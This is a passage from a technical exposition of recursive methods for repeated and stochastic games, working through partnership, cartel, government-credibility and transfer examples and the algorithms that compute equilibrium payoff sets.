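The calculation also yields instructions for play. One equilibrium worth 1.75 begins as follows.

| Payoff to be delivered | Action of both partners | Promise after a good signal | Promise after a bad signal |
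|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | Work | 1.75 | 1.47 |
| 1.47 | Shirk | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 1.64 | Work | 1.62 | 1.35 |

After the first bad signal, the partners shirk for one period and then work again with a lower target of 1.64, which another bad signal would reduce to 1.35. This equilibrium reaches 1.75 without a random draw, whereas shirking for two periods after every bad signal gives only 1.71. However, the strategy is more complicated because the partners must keep track of what they have promised.

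Less patient partners may need the public draw to reach some payoffs. At δ = 0.6, working produces only payoffs from 1.70 to 1.75, because the required gap between promises is almost as long as the segment. Shirking produces payoffs up to 1.05. If the partners do not randomise their actions, they can reach the payoffs in between only by letting the draw decide whether they work or shirk. Below the threshold of δ = 0.588 found earlier, the required gap is longer than the segment.

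A much smaller set can also pass the test. Levin checks a pair of payoffs in a noisy prisoner's dilemma, where players cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one. The same strategy works in the partnership at δ = 0.9 if the good signal has probability 0.3 when both shirk. Each partner expects 1.61 after a good signal and 1.17 after a bad one. This difference of 0.43 is large enough to make both work after a good signal. If it were too large, a partner would work alone after a bad signal to try to bring back the good one. Here working alone lowers today's weighted payoff by 0.1 and brings an expected gain of only 0.08, so the two-point set is self-generating. Each partner needs to remember only the latest signal, but gets 0.14 less than in the best symmetric equilibrium.

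Both tests use equal promises. They prove that the payoffs tested are equilibrium payoffs, but they don't rule out others, because a PPE may also treat the partners unequally.

### Why a best equilibrium exists

B is monotone in W. If W is contained in W′, then B(δ, W) is contained in B(δ, W′), since players with more promises to choose from can still use the old ones.

B also maps compact sets, which are bounded and include all their limit points, to compact sets. Suppose a sequence of payoffs, each decomposable on a compact set W, converges to v. Along some subsequence, today's actions and tomorrow's promises converge as well. The limiting promises are in W, and they satisfy the incentive conditions because weak inequalities that hold along a sequence also hold in the limit. So v is decomposable on W too.

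These two properties imply that E(δ) is compact. Let Ē be E(δ) together with its limit points. Since E(δ) = B(δ, E(δ)) and Ē contains E(δ), E(δ) lies inside B(δ, Ē). That set is closed, so it also contains Ē, which makes Ē self-generating. Ē is bounded because E(δ) is, so Ē lies inside E(δ), and E(δ) therefore contains its limit points.

Compactness guarantees that a best equilibrium exists. Without it, there could be a sequence of ever better equilibria whose payoffs approach a limit that no equilibrium reaches. Wolitzky also uses compactness to show that applying B repeatedly, starting from the set of all feasible payoffs, shrinks that set to E(δ).

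### What more patience adds

More patience might seem bound to enlarge the set of equilibrium payoffs, but the proof requires convexity. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. Suppose that W is convex, and that players with discount factor δ can produce some v in W with promises from W. At a higher discount factor δ′ they can use the same action today and replace each promise w(y) with the average

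λ w(y) + (1 − λ) v, where λ = δ(1 − δ′)/[δ′(1 − δ)].

The new promises are in W because W is convex. They vary less with the signal, which exactly offsets the greater weight that players now put on the future, so the incentives and the payoff v stay the same. In the partnership, the promise after a bad signal rises from 1.47 to 1.62 when δ goes from 0.9 to 0.95. With public randomisation, E(δ) is convex, so every payoff in it remains an equilibrium payoff as δ rises.

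Without public randomisation, raising δ can remove a payoff from the equilibrium set. In the prisoner's dilemma with perfect monitoring, (3/2, 0) is an equilibrium payoff at δ = 1/2 but not at δ = 0.51, at least in pure strategies. The pair lies on the edge of the feasible set between (1, 1) and (2, −1), so players can reach it only by mixing these two outcomes over time, with a total weight of one half on (2, −1). At δ = 1/2, the first period has that weight. At δ = 0.51, it has a weight of only 0.49, so later periods must supply the other 0.01. Repeating (2, −1) in any of the next five periods would add too much. If the players wait longer, the second player's continuation payoff falls below 0 by the seventh period, and she would rather defect.

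*The use of public randomization in discounted repeated games* (2010) gives an example in which the equilibrium set without public randomisation is not convex however large δ is, and the set of pure-strategy payoffs does not always grow as δ increases. This is compatible with Fudenberg and Maskin's *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games* (1991), which showed that sufficiently patient players can reach any feasible, individually rational payoffs without public randomisation. The patience required can depend on the payoff, so some payoffs may still be missing at any given δ.

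Even when a payoff can still be achieved at a higher δ, the strategy behind it may have to change, just as more patient partners had to forgive bad signals more often to keep getting 1.75. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studies strategies that remain an equilibrium at every sufficiently high discount factor. How restrictive this requirement is depends on what the players can observe.

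### What better signals add

Scrambling signals makes them less informative. Suppose the partners no longer see the signal, only a clerk's report that is wrong 5 percent of the time. The report is good with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86 when both work, and still with probability 0.5 when one shirks. The best strongly symmetric payoff falls from 1.75 to 1.61, and the lowest discount factor at which the partners can cooperate rises from 0.588 to 0.633.

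The clerk's report is what the statistician David Blackwell called a garbling of the original signal, because one can produce it by adding noise to the signal without knowing what the players did. Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, proved that the set of pure-strategy sequential equilibrium payoffs expands when the signal improves in Blackwell's sense. Wolitzky's version covers PPE payoffs when the set under the poorer signal is convex.

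The proof uses B and starts from any promises that work with the clerk's reports. At δ = 0.9, the best symmetric scheme promises 1.61 after a good report and 1.30 after a bad one. Partners who see the true signal can instead promise the average of the promises that would have followed the clerk's report. This average is 0.95 × 1.61 + 0.05 × 1.30 ≈ 1.60 after a good signal and about 1.32 after a bad one. Whatever the partners do today, they expect the same promise as before, so their incentives and payoffs are unchanged. The averages are available as promises because the set of available promises is convex. Every payoff that players can produce with the poorer signal is therefore still available with the better one.

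The theorem guarantees only that the set does not shrink. To ensure that it grows, Kandori adds further conditions, including that the noise can turn any signal into any other. The economist's blog post *Information in Repeated Games* (2005) explains that in a cartel like Green and Porter's, less noisy demand improves the best symmetric equilibrium and makes the worst one more severe. The harsher threat helps support the better equilibrium. Many pairs of signals cannot be ranked because neither is a garbling of the other, and the theorem does not apply to them.

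### When extreme promises are enough

An extreme point of a set is a point that is not an average of two other points in the set. The extreme points of the segment from (0, 0) to (1.75, 1.75) are its two ends. With public randomisation, players only need to promise extreme points, because they can replace any other promise in the set with a lottery over extreme points that has the same average, without changing anyone's payoff or incentives. In tolerant grim trigger, for example, instead of promising 1.47 after a bad signal, the partners continue with 1.75 with probability 0.84 and otherwise drop to 0. Economists call promises that use only extreme points "bang-bang".

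If there are only finitely many signals and no public draw, extreme promises may not be enough. Suppose the partners at δ = 0.9 can promise only 0 or 1.75. To make each other work, they must promise 1.75 after a good signal and 0 after a bad one, which gives them

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1.75 ≈ 1.62.

The segment is self-generating without a draw, so 1.75 is an equilibrium payoff. But the partners can reach it only by promising a future payoff between the extremes, because with just two signals they cannot punish a bad signal only some of the time.

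A continuous signal provides one. Suppose every bad signal comes with a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the partners' actions. The partners could forgive the bad signal when the number is below 0.84 and stop cooperating otherwise. A continuously varying market price can serve the same purpose. All prices within a very narrow band are almost equally good evidence of cheating, so firms can punish after some prices in the band and not after others.

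This is why Abreu and his co-authors could prove their bang-bang theorem without a separate random draw. The 1986 working-paper version of their paper shows that optimal promises can take the bang-bang form and also includes results on when they must.

The theorem is most useful when the set has few extreme points. In a strongly symmetric equilibrium there are only two, and the problem reduces to choosing the probability of the good continuation after each signal. In general, the payoff set of two players is a region of the plane that may have many corners or a curved edge. Wolitzky considers the theorem less helpful for solving such games by hand, although it still helps in numerical work and in models with one employer and one worker.

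### Assumptions of the 1990 paper and later extensions

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti considered only pure strategies. They also assumed that the set of possible signals is the same whatever the players do, so no signal proves that someone has deviated. Every public history can then occur in equilibrium, so they did not need to specify what players should believe after a signal that should have been impossible.

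Later versions of the method drop both restrictions by working directly with PPE, where players' beliefs about hidden actions don't matter, even after a signal that reveals a deviation. The two theorems then hold under perfect monitoring, as in the prisoner's dilemma above, and when players randomise. They also hold with finitely many signals. Only the bang-bang theorem needs a continuous signal or a public draw.

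When players randomise, E(δ) may leave out some equilibrium payoffs. Kandori and Obara (2006) found in *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited* that players can sometimes make better use of the same signals if their strategies also depend on their own past actions.

Other work keeps the recursive idea but changes what players know or who can deviate. Prokopovych and Smith (2003) let players observe one another's actions and also receive private, correlated recommendations. They used recursive methods like those of Abreu and his co-authors, and found that the set of equilibrium payoffs need not be convex and may be strictly larger than the set that public randomisation allows. *On Conservative Stable Standard of Behavior and Perfect Coalitional Equilibrium (2026)* considers deviations by groups and replaces sets of payoffs with sets of paths of play. A path is acceptable if, for every possible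 deviation by a group, some continuation path from the same set leaves at least one member of the group no better off. In a stochastic game, the environment changes, so players need a separate set of promises for each state.

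## Games with a changing state: one payoff set for each state

Suppose the partners face the same payoff table as before in a slump, but every payoff is three times as large in a boom. Each period is equally likely to be a boom or a slump, regardless of what happened earlier. The partners see which it is before they decide whether to work. The good signal still has probability 0.9 if both work and 0.5 if one shirks.

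At δ = 0.9, the best symmetric equilibrium gives each partner 3.675 if play starts in a boom and 3.325 if it starts in a slump (calculated below). A promise of 3.6 for next period is therefore credible if that period is a boom but not if it is a slump, so a single set of promises cannot be correct for both states. If the set contained every payoff available in at least one state, B would allow promises that nobody can keep, and if it contained only the payoffs available in both, B would leave out some equilibria.

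### The state-by-state operator

The remedy is to give each state ω its own set of promises, W^ω. Write W for the whole family of sets. A payoff vector v belongs to B^ω(δ, W) if there are an action profile a and promises w(y, ω′), one for each signal y and next state ω′, such that every w(y, ω′) comes from W^ω′ and

v = (1 − δ) u^ω(a) + δ Σ π^ω(y, ω′ | a) w(y, ω′),

where the sum runs over all signals and next states. No player may gain by deviating, so for every player i and every other action aᵢ′,

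vᵢ ≥ (1 − δ) uᵢ^ω(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) + δ Σ π^ω(y, ω′ | aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) wᵢ(y, ω′).

A deviation can now also change the probability of each future state, and therefore which continuation payoffs can be promised for the next period. If shirking wears out the partners' machine, the lower payoffs in the worn state deter shirking even if nobody punishes it. But a deviation may also lead to a state in which the other players can no longer punish harshly.

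Let E^ω(δ) be the set of PPE payoffs when play starts in state ω. These sets satisfy

E^ω(δ) = B^ω(δ, E(δ)) for every ω,

and they are the largest bounded family that does. A bounded family is self-generating if W^ω ⊂ B^ω(δ, W) for every state, and all its payoffs are then PPE payoffs. The proof is the same as before, except that the players decompose each promised payoff in the set for the new state. The sets must pass the test together, because the promises that support a payoff in one state usually include payoffs in the others.

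This recursion needs no assumption about how the state changes. For very patient players, Fudenberg and Yamamoto use a version that extends until the current state next recurs, and Hörner and colleagues use one that extends over a fixed number of periods.

When the state changes, an equilibrium payoff may cease to be one as players become more patient, even with public randomisation. The earlier argument replaced each promised payoff with an average of that promise and today's payoff v, but v belongs to the set for today's state and may not belong to the set for tomorrow's. When δ rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the best symmetric payoff starting from a boom falls from 3.675 to about 3.59, because the current boom has less weight in the discounted average.

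### Booms, slumps and the temptation to shirk

Let s be today's stakes, 1 or 3, and let V be the average of the best symmetric payoffs in the two states. The worst symmetric payoff is 0 in both states. Since tomorrow's state does not depend on today's state, actions or signal, the partners' incentives depend only on the continuation payoff promised after each signal, averaged over tomorrow's two possible states.

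The incentive condition is the earlier one with a gain from shirking of s instead of 1, so the expected promise must be lower after a bad signal than after a good one by

s(1 − δ)/(0.4δ).

As before, false alarms cost the partners a quarter of the stakes, so the best payoff at stakes s is

vₛ = (1 − δ)(2s − s/4) + δV = 1.75s(1 − δ) + δV.

The stakes average 2, so averaging this equation over the two states gives V = 3.5. At δ = 0.9, the equation then gives the payoffs of 3.675 and 3.325 quoted above.

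These payoffs require effort in both states, and the partners can lose at most V. The required loss must therefore satisfy

s(1 − δ)/(0.4δ) ≤ 3.5.

In a slump this holds if δ is at least 0.417, and in a boom if δ is at least 3/4.4 ≈ 0.682, so the boom is the binding state. With constant stakes of any size the threshold was 0.588, because the temptation to shirk and the value of future cooperation both grow in proportion to the stakes. Compared with a partnership whose stakes are always 1, the temptation in a boom is three times as large, but future cooperation is worth only twice as much.

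If booms and slumps tend to last, a boom today makes future cooperation more valuable. When each state has a three-quarters chance of continuing, the threshold falls to about 0.655.

Below the threshold, the partners cannot keep working in slumps while shirking in booms, because most of what they stand to lose in a slump is the profit from future booms. If they worked only in slumps, V would be 0.875, and they could sustain this only if δ were at least 0.741. At δ = 0.68, therefore, no strongly symmetric equilibrium in pure strategies has any cooperation.

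They can do better by reducing the stakes. Suppose in a boom they can publicly turn away some business before deciding whether to work, so that the stakes fall from 3 to a smaller number k. Then V = 1.75(1 + k)/2, and the largest k they can sustain satisfies k(1 − δ)/(0.4δ) = V.

| δ | Highest stakes they can sustain in a boom | Average payoff V | Average payoff if they cannot reduce the stakes |
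|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.11 | 1.84 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 1.86 | 2.50 | 0 |
| 0.67 | 2.46 | 3.02 | 0 |
| 0.682 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 3.50 |

### Why a cartel may cut prices in a boom

Firms in a cartel can make the same kind of adjustment through their prices. In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) consider firms that observe current demand before they act. The 1984 working-paper version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, presents the argument for N firms that choose prices and have the same constant unit cost.

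Let Π be each of the N firms' share of today's monopoly profit. A firm that slightly undercuts the others serves the whole market and earns almost NΠ, so it gains almost (N − 1)Π. All firms then price at cost forever, and the cheater loses its future collusive profits, whose present value is K. Since demand shocks are independent over time, K is the same in a boom as in a slump, but Π rises with demand. Once (N − 1)Π exceeds K, the firms can no longer sustain the monopoly price and must lower it until each earns only K/(N − 1). As demand increases further, their profit stays at this limit while their sales grow, so the price continues to fall.

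K depends on how much the firms can earn in every future state, including states where they hold prices down. We therefore have to solve for K and the limits on profit together, as with the family of sets above.

These low prices are part of the agreement, whereas Green and Porter's price wars are punishments. Firms can see their rivals' prices, so no firm cheats and no punishment takes place. The partners in the boom-and-slump game may have to limit the stakes in a boom and also lose some payoff to false alarms.

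Rotemberg and Saloner cite the railways of the 1880s, car makers in the 1950s and cement prices in support of their theory, although Ellison later found little evidence for it in the railway data. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of American manufacturing, found little sign of price wars in booms or recessions. But in industries with high profit margins, prices moved against the business cycle more than in other industries, as the theory predicts.

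### Markov play and the choice of state

In the boom-and-slump game, the partners' actions do not affect future states, so if they use Markov strategies, which depend only on the current state, they shirk in both states and get 0. The best symmetric equilibrium gives them an average of 3.5 because their strategies also depend on history. At δ = 0.9, for example, they can use a public draw to end cooperation after 24 percent of bad signals in booms and 8 percent of those in slumps.

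Whether a strategy is Markov depends on what counts as the state. Fudenberg and Yamamoto point out that one can always add the latest public signal to the state. At constant stakes, working after a good signal and shirking after a bad one was a PPE but not a Markov perfect equilibrium. It becomes Markov perfect if the state includes the last signal. Goldlücke and Kranz (2015), in *Discounted Stochastic Games with Voluntary Transfers*, use a similar example with observed actions to show how sensitive Markov payoffs are to the definition of the state. Adding a record of observed actions to the state does not change the full set of equilibrium payoffs.

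Applied economists nonetheless often study Markov perfect equilibria, because the strategies are simple and there are fast algorithms for finding one equilibrium. These algorithms are generally not guaranteed to find every equilibrium.

### Governments that cannot commit

A government may announce low taxes or stable money and later have reason to break its promise. If it could bind itself forever, it would choose what economists call a Ramsey plan. Otherwise, each future government must want to carry out its part of the plan, and Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti's method can find the plans that meet this condition.

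In the simplest versions, the public only has to forecast what the government will do this period. A single promised payoff for the government is then enough to describe the future, as QuantEcon's lecture *Credible Government Policies* explains. When people save or hold money, their choices today also depend on what they expect tomorrow. Roberto Chang's 1998 monetary model therefore adds a second promise.

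QuantEcon's *Credible Government Policies in a Model of Chang* sets out the model. Households like to hold money with high purchasing power. The government can raise that purchasing power by withdrawing money from circulation, but it needs taxes to do so, and taxes reduce output. Let m be a household's real money balances, c its consumption, u(c) the utility of consumption and v(m) the utility of holding money. Unless the household is at the upper limit on its balances, it chooses m so that

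m[u′(c) − v′(m)] = δθ′,

where u′ and v′ are marginal utilities. On the left is what the household gives up by holding money instead of consuming, less the direct benefit of holding it. On the right, θ′ measures what that money will be worth next period in terms of marginal utility. It depends on next period's consumption, real balances and money growth. However complicated the government's future policy is, it affects the household's choice of m only through θ′.

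A promise is therefore a pair (w′, θ′), where w′ is the continuation value for the government, which cares about households' welfare. The promise must include θ′ because two future policies with the same value to the government may give households different reasons to hold money today.

Chang's operator takes a set Z of such pairs and returns the pairs (w, θ) that the government and households can produce today. For every rate of money growth the government might choose, including ones nobody expects, the plan must specify how households respond and which pair from Z follows. The households' response must satisfy the condition above, and the government must not gain by choosing an unexpected rate. No single household is large enough to affect the economy, so the plan does not need to include punishments for households.

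Households choose their money balances after seeing what the government has done, so part of the punishment for a surprise can come in the same period. Chang simplifies the test for credibility by finding the worst credible outcome for the government after each possible deviation. The largest of these values is the payoff from the most tempting deviation, and a plan is credible if the government's payoff is at least that large at every point. The factorisation and the self-generation theorem hold for the set of credible pairs.

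In an economy with capital, players inherit a state, the capital stock. A government can tax existing factories and machines without reducing the stock, but people who expect the tax will invest less. *Sequential Equilibria in a Ramsey Tax Model* (Phelan and Stacchetti, 2001) characterises all the equilibrium values of such an economy. Each capital stock has its own set of pairs, and each pair consists of a payoff for the government and the marginal value that households place on their capital. Today's saving determines tomorrow's capital stock, and the pair promised for tomorrow must come from the set for that stock.

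The marginal value enters through the households' Euler condition, which equates the utility lost by saving a little more today with the discounted utility gained tomorrow. Phelan and Stacchetti report that using this condition in the recursive method greatly simplifies the problem. Without it, one would have to describe the future in enough detail for households to work out how much to save.

In *Time-consistent optimal fiscal policy over the business cycle*, Feng (2015) computed equilibrium payoffs for a fluctuating economy calibrated to the United States. In the best equilibrium, the tax on capital income rises slightly in good times while the tax on labour income falls. This pattern matches the cyclical behaviour of American taxes better than solutions that ignore history do. Being unable to commit costs about 0.22 percent of consumption compared with the Ramsey plan, so reputation can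 achieve most of what a binding commitment would in this economy.

### When players can pay one another

The sets become much simpler if players can make voluntary payments. Jonathan Levin showed in 2003 that when an employer and a worker interact repeatedly and can pay each other, contracts that are the same each period can achieve every PPE payoff. Goldlücke and Kranz extended this to repeated games in general in *Infinitely repeated games with public monitoring and monetary transfers* (2012), and to stochastic games in a later paper. They assume that players are risk-neutral, observe all payments and can also burn money.

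A payment at the start lets players divide the total payoff in any way that gives each at least their lowest equilibrium payoff. The payoff set for each state ω therefore depends only on the highest total payoff S(ω) and each player's lowest equilibrium payoff Lᵢ(ω). With two players, the set is a triangle determined by these three numbers.

In the original partnership with constant stakes, L is 0 for both partners. For both to work, a bad signal must reduce each partner's payoff by 2.5 in present value. A payment from one to the other would strengthen one partner's incentive and weaken the other's by the same amount, so they have to burn 5 in total. They do this one time in ten, which reduces the joint payoff from 4 to 3.5, or 1.75 each. Money therefore does not raise the joint payoff, but it lets the partners divide that payoff as (3.5, 0), which is outside the original feasible region.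 Every equilibrium without payments remains available when payments are allowed, so 3.5 is also the most the partners can earn together in any pure-strategy PPE without payments.

Payments help more when one player is more tempted to defect than the other. In an example by Goldlücke and Kranz with observed actions, player 1 gets 4 from mutual cooperation, 5 from defecting alone and 0 from mutual defection. Player 2 gets 2, 6 and 1 in the same cases. Without payments, permanent cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.2 for player 1 and 0.8 for player 2. If player 1 pays player 2 the equivalent of 1.5 per period, both need only 0.5.

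For stochastic games with observed actions, this balancing reduces all the incentive conditions for a profile a in state ω to one inequality:

(1 − δ) Σᵢ uᵢ^ω(a) + δ E[S(ω′) | ω, a] ≥ Σᵢ Dᵢ.

Dᵢ is the most player i could get by choosing any action today and then receiving the lowest payoff Lᵢ in the next state. In a repeated game, a single number based on the gap between S and the sum of the Lᵢ summarises the future. One number is not enough when different deviations lead to different states, so one must track each player's punishment payoff in each state. If actions are hidden, the total must also account for any money players must burn.

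After an observed deviation, the offender can pay a fine equal to the loss the punishment would have caused them, and everyone returns to efficient play. Players carry out the harmful punishment only if the offender refuses to pay, and after one period they offer the choice again. The citric acid and lysine cartels used similar payments, requiring members who exceeded their sales quotas to buy from their competitors in the next period.

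Goldlücke and Kranz apply the method to two sellers of mineral water who draw on reservoirs that refill at random. The state is the amount of water each has left. As reserves grow from a low level, the best collusive price falls, because water is less scarce. The price rises again once both reservoirs are nearly full, because each firm can then punish cheating more harshly by flooding the market.

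Their model of a durable product shows how much harm hidden actions can do when the state changes permanently. In each period until the product exists, an agent chooses effort e between 0 and 1 at cost ce, and e is the probability that it will exist next period. From then on, it gives the buyer 1 per period forever. If the buyer observes effort, the agent can be induced to choose e exactly when

(1 − δ)c ≤ δ²(1 − e).

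At δ = 0.9 and c = 2, the highest possible effort is about 0.75. Full effort is impossible at any δ below 1. Once the product exists, the agent has nothing left to withhold, so the buyer will not pay. The buyer can reward effort only if the attempt fails and the relationship continues.

If the buyer sees only whether the product exists, even this reward stops working, because paying the agent after a failure would encourage the agent to fail. The agent then exerts no effort, however patient both parties are, but in a standard repeated relationship with noisy signals of effort, patience would make nearly efficient effort possible.

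Effort becomes possible again if the agent can destroy the finished product at a cost k. At δ = 0.9, the buyer would pay up to 9 to prevent this, more than enough to reward full effort, which costs 2. The agent is willing to carry out the threat if k is at most 6.3, because the two would then start again and the buyer could give the agent the entire gain from a replacement. Threatening only to end cooperation would not make the buyer pay, because the buyer would keep the product.

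## Computing the payoff sets

In the examples so far, symmetry or payments between players reduced each payoff set to a few numbers that one can find by algebra. Otherwise, one has to compute the set numerically. The basic algorithm uses the operator B, which turns the payoffs players can promise for tomorrow into the payoffs they can get today. The algorithm starts with a set W₀ that contains every equilibrium payoff, such as the set of all feasible and individually rational payoffs, and applies B repeatedly to get W₁, W₂ and so on until the set stops changing.

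Every set in the sequence contains all the equilibrium payoffs. W₀ contains the equilibrium set E(δ), and enlarging the set of continuation payoffs never removes a payoff that players can support, so W₁ contains B(δ, E(δ)), which equals E(δ). The same argument applies to every later set. Each set also lies inside the one before, so the sets shrink towards a limit. Because the sets are compact, B maps this limit to itself. The limit is therefore self-generating and contains only equilibrium payoffs.

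The result depends on the starting set. In the partnership game, the set containing only (0, 0) is a fixed point of B, so a run that started there would never add any other payoffs.

### The partnership game by hand

Take the partnership with p = 0.9 and q = 0.5 again, and consider only equal payoffs. W₀ then runs from 0 to 2. Let x be the upper end of the current set. The partners do best by working today, promising x after a good signal, and promising just enough less after a bad one to deter shirking. The new upper end is

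1.75(1 − δ) + δx,

provided that the required gap between the promises, (1 − δ)/(0.4δ), is no larger than x. If it is larger, both partners shirk today and get at most δx. The lower end is always 0.

| Round | Upper end at δ = 0.9 | Upper end at δ = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.975 | 1.893 |
| 2 | 1.9525 | 1.831 |
| 3 | 1.932 | 1.044 |
| 4 | 1.914 | 0.595 |
| 5 | 1.898 | 0.339 |

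At δ = 0.9, the distance to the true value of 1.75 falls by 10% in each round, and the algorithm takes 31 rounds to get within 0.01. At δ = 0.99 it takes about 320 rounds, so it converges more slowly when players are more patient.

At δ = 0.57, the promises must differ by 1.886. The sets that end at 2 and 1.893 are just long enough for this, so effort remains possible for two rounds. The next set ends at 1.831, which is too short, so from then on the partners can only shirk, and the set shrinks to zero.

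The collapse comes later when δ is just below the threshold of 0.5882. At δ = 0.588, effort survives ten rounds. A program set to stop once the upper end moves by less than 0.005 stops after seven rounds and returns 1.756, although the true answer is 0.

A set from an unfinished run is therefore only an outer bound, which contains every equilibrium payoff but may also contain others. Yeltekin, Cai and Judd (2017), in *Computing Equilibria of Dynamic Games*, point out that a slightly lower discount factor can eliminate substantial cooperation, which also makes the results sensitive to small numerical errors.

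### Trapping the set between two polygons

Judd, Yeltekin and Conklin (2003), in *Computing Supergame Equilibria*, dealt with this problem by computing an inner bound as well. They assumed perfect monitoring and public randomisation. Perfect monitoring simplifies the task because everyone sees a deviation and can respond with the deviator's worst available payoff. For each action profile a, one then has to choose only a single promise w, for the case in which everyone complies. Player i complies if

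(1 − δ) uᵢ(a) + δwᵢ ≥ (1 − δ) × (i's best payoff today from deviating) + δ × (i's lowest payoff in W).

For the outer bound, the user picks a number of directions in the plane, such as 72 spaced evenly around a circle. For each direction h and each profile a, the computer looks for the promise w in W that satisfies these conditions and makes

h · [(1 − δ) u(a) + δw]

as large as possible. This is a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly. The largest value over all profiles shows how far B(δ, W) extends in direction h, and a line drawn there at right angles to h marks the limit. Together, the lines for all directions enclose a polygon that contains B(δ, W).

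For the inner bound, the computer joins the best points to form a polygon inside B(δ, W). The computation usually starts from the final outer polygon, shrunk by 2 or 3 percent. If this smaller polygon is self-generating, every payoff in it is an equilibrium payoff, and further rounds can only enlarge it.

In the partnership at δ = 0.9, the upper end after ten rounds is 1.837. Reducing it by 2 percent gives 1.800, and the segment up to that point narrowly failed the earlier test, but a reduction of 5 percent, to 1.745, is enough to pass. The best symmetric payoff therefore lies between 1.745 and 1.837.

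A third stage finds the behaviour that produces a given payoff. The computer looks up an action profile and a promise that together yield the payoff, then does the same for the promise, and so on.

Yeltekin and her co-authors extended all three stages to games with states. The computer keeps one polygon for each state and solves the linear programs state by state, taking promises and punishments from the next state's polygon. They applied the method to firms that invest in production capacity. Economists had often studied this setting by considering only symmetric Markov equilibria or by assuming that firms choose capacity only once.

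### Keeping only a few corners

Each application of B can add corners to a polygon, and the basic algorithm does not limit their number. But Abreu and Sannikov (2012) proved in *An Algorithm for Two-Player Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring* that the final set has at most three corners per action profile, so at most 27 in a game with nine action profiles.

The argument starts with a corner v of the equilibrium set, produced by playing a today and promising w. If both players strictly prefer to comply, the promise can move slightly from w towards v without tempting either to deviate, and it stays in the set because the set is convex. The resulting payoff z is also in the set and is slightly further from w than v is. Since v lies between w and z, it can't be a corner. The only exception is when v, w and u(a) coincide, meaning that the players repeat a forever.

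Every other corner therefore requires a promise that leaves at least one player exactly indifferent. With two players, each player's indifference condition is a straight line, which intersects a convex set in a segment with two endpoints. The two lines give at most four promises for each profile, and a more careful argument reduces the bound on corners to three.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with perfect monitoring, mutual cooperation gives (1, 1), a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −1. Let δ = 1/2.

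- Each player needs a promise of at least 1 to cooperate. Repeating mutual cooperation provides this, so it gives the corner (1, 1).
- If player 1 cooperates alone, today's payoffs are (−1, 2). She is exactly indifferent when her promise is 1. The two promises at the ends of that line are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which lead to (0, 1) and (0, 3/2).
- Exchanging the players' roles gives (1, 0) and (3/2, 0).
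- Mutual defection gives (0, 0).

The equilibrium set is the four-sided region with corners (0, 0), (3/2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3/2). The full operator B also allows the promise (3/2, 0) when player 1 cooperates alone. With that promise, player 1 strictly prefers to comply, and the resulting payoff pair, (1/4, 1), lies inside the region.

The algorithm keeps only these few points in every round. The right points depend on the players' worst equilibrium payoffs, which are not yet known. Abreu and Sannikov therefore start with punishments at least as harsh as any equilibrium allows, and make them milder only as the computation rules out harsher ones. They proved that the resulting sets always contain the equilibrium set and converge to it.

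To compare speeds, they used an example from Judd and colleagues, a duopoly in which each firm has 15 possible outputs and δ = 0.8. Their program needed 8 rounds and 0.34 seconds. The older method, with 72 directions and the same error threshold, needed 48 rounds and 6 minutes 51 seconds. The comparison is crude because the programs were in different languages, but the newer method also scales better in theory. If the number of directions grows in proportion to the number M of action profiles, the work per round grows at least as fast as M³ for the older method and like M log M for the newer one.

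Once the computer has found which promises produce each corner, one can write these relations as equations and often solve them exactly. In a duopoly with three outputs per firm and δ = 0.4, the first firm's lowest equilibrium payoff is (3573 − √12,520,729)/80, or about 0.43. Such formulas show how the set responds to small changes in costs or demand.

Abreu and Sannikov also found that the computation of the inner bound can fail at its first step. In one of their games, the equilibrium set at δ = 0.6 is a thin triangle with corners (0, 0), (490, 440) and (440, 490). Even shrinking this exact triangle by 2 percent does not give a self-generating set, because the first application of the operator moves some corners outwards and others inwards. They remedy this by continuing to apply the operator and checking whether a later set contains the shrunken triangle. If one does, all the sets produced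 along the way consist of equilibrium payoffs.

### Changing states and three players

Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov (2020), in *Algorithms for Stochastic Games with Perfect Monitoring*, extended these ideas to games with states. Their algorithm combines two standard ways of solving decision problems. Value iteration extends the calculation by one period in each round, as in the calculations with B above. Policy iteration calculates the value of following a fixed rule of behaviour forever, then improves the rule where possible. The algorithm uses policy iteration when the incentive conditions are slack and value iteration when they bind.

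An example in Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov (2020), *Supplement to “Algorithms for Stochastic Games with Perfect Monitoring”*, shows why this saves time. Two players face a prisoner's dilemma in one of two states. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 in the left state and 3 in the right one, and mutual defection gives 0 and 2. If both take the same action, the state stays the same with probability 1/3, and otherwise with probability 1/2. The discount factor is 2/3. If both always cooperate, the values of the two states satisfy

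v(left) = (1/3) × 1 + (2/3) × [(1/3) v(left) + (2/3) v(right)]

v(right) = (1/3) × 3 + (2/3) × [(2/3) v(left) + (1/3) v(right)].

Solving the equations gives 19/11 and 25/11 at once, whereas value iteration would need about 45 rounds to reduce the initial error by a factor of 100 million. When an incentive condition binds, the players can't continue with the same rule, because a player needs a particular promise as a reward for complying. The program then takes that promise from the current approximation of the payoff sets. It solved the whole game in 0.37 seconds, finding a payoff set with six corners for the left state and one with four for the right.

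With three players, there is no limit on the number of corners. An incentive condition is now a plane instead of a line, and it can cut the payoff set in a polygon with many corners. In an example with δ = 1/2, three players either all get 4 today, or two get 8 and the third gets 0. The player who gets 0 could secure 3 by deviating, so complying requires a promised future payoff of at least 6. Every edge of the payoff set that crosses the plane where this promised payoff equals 6 can produce a new corner. Each round adds 12 corners, without end, and the equilibrium set has infinitely many corners.

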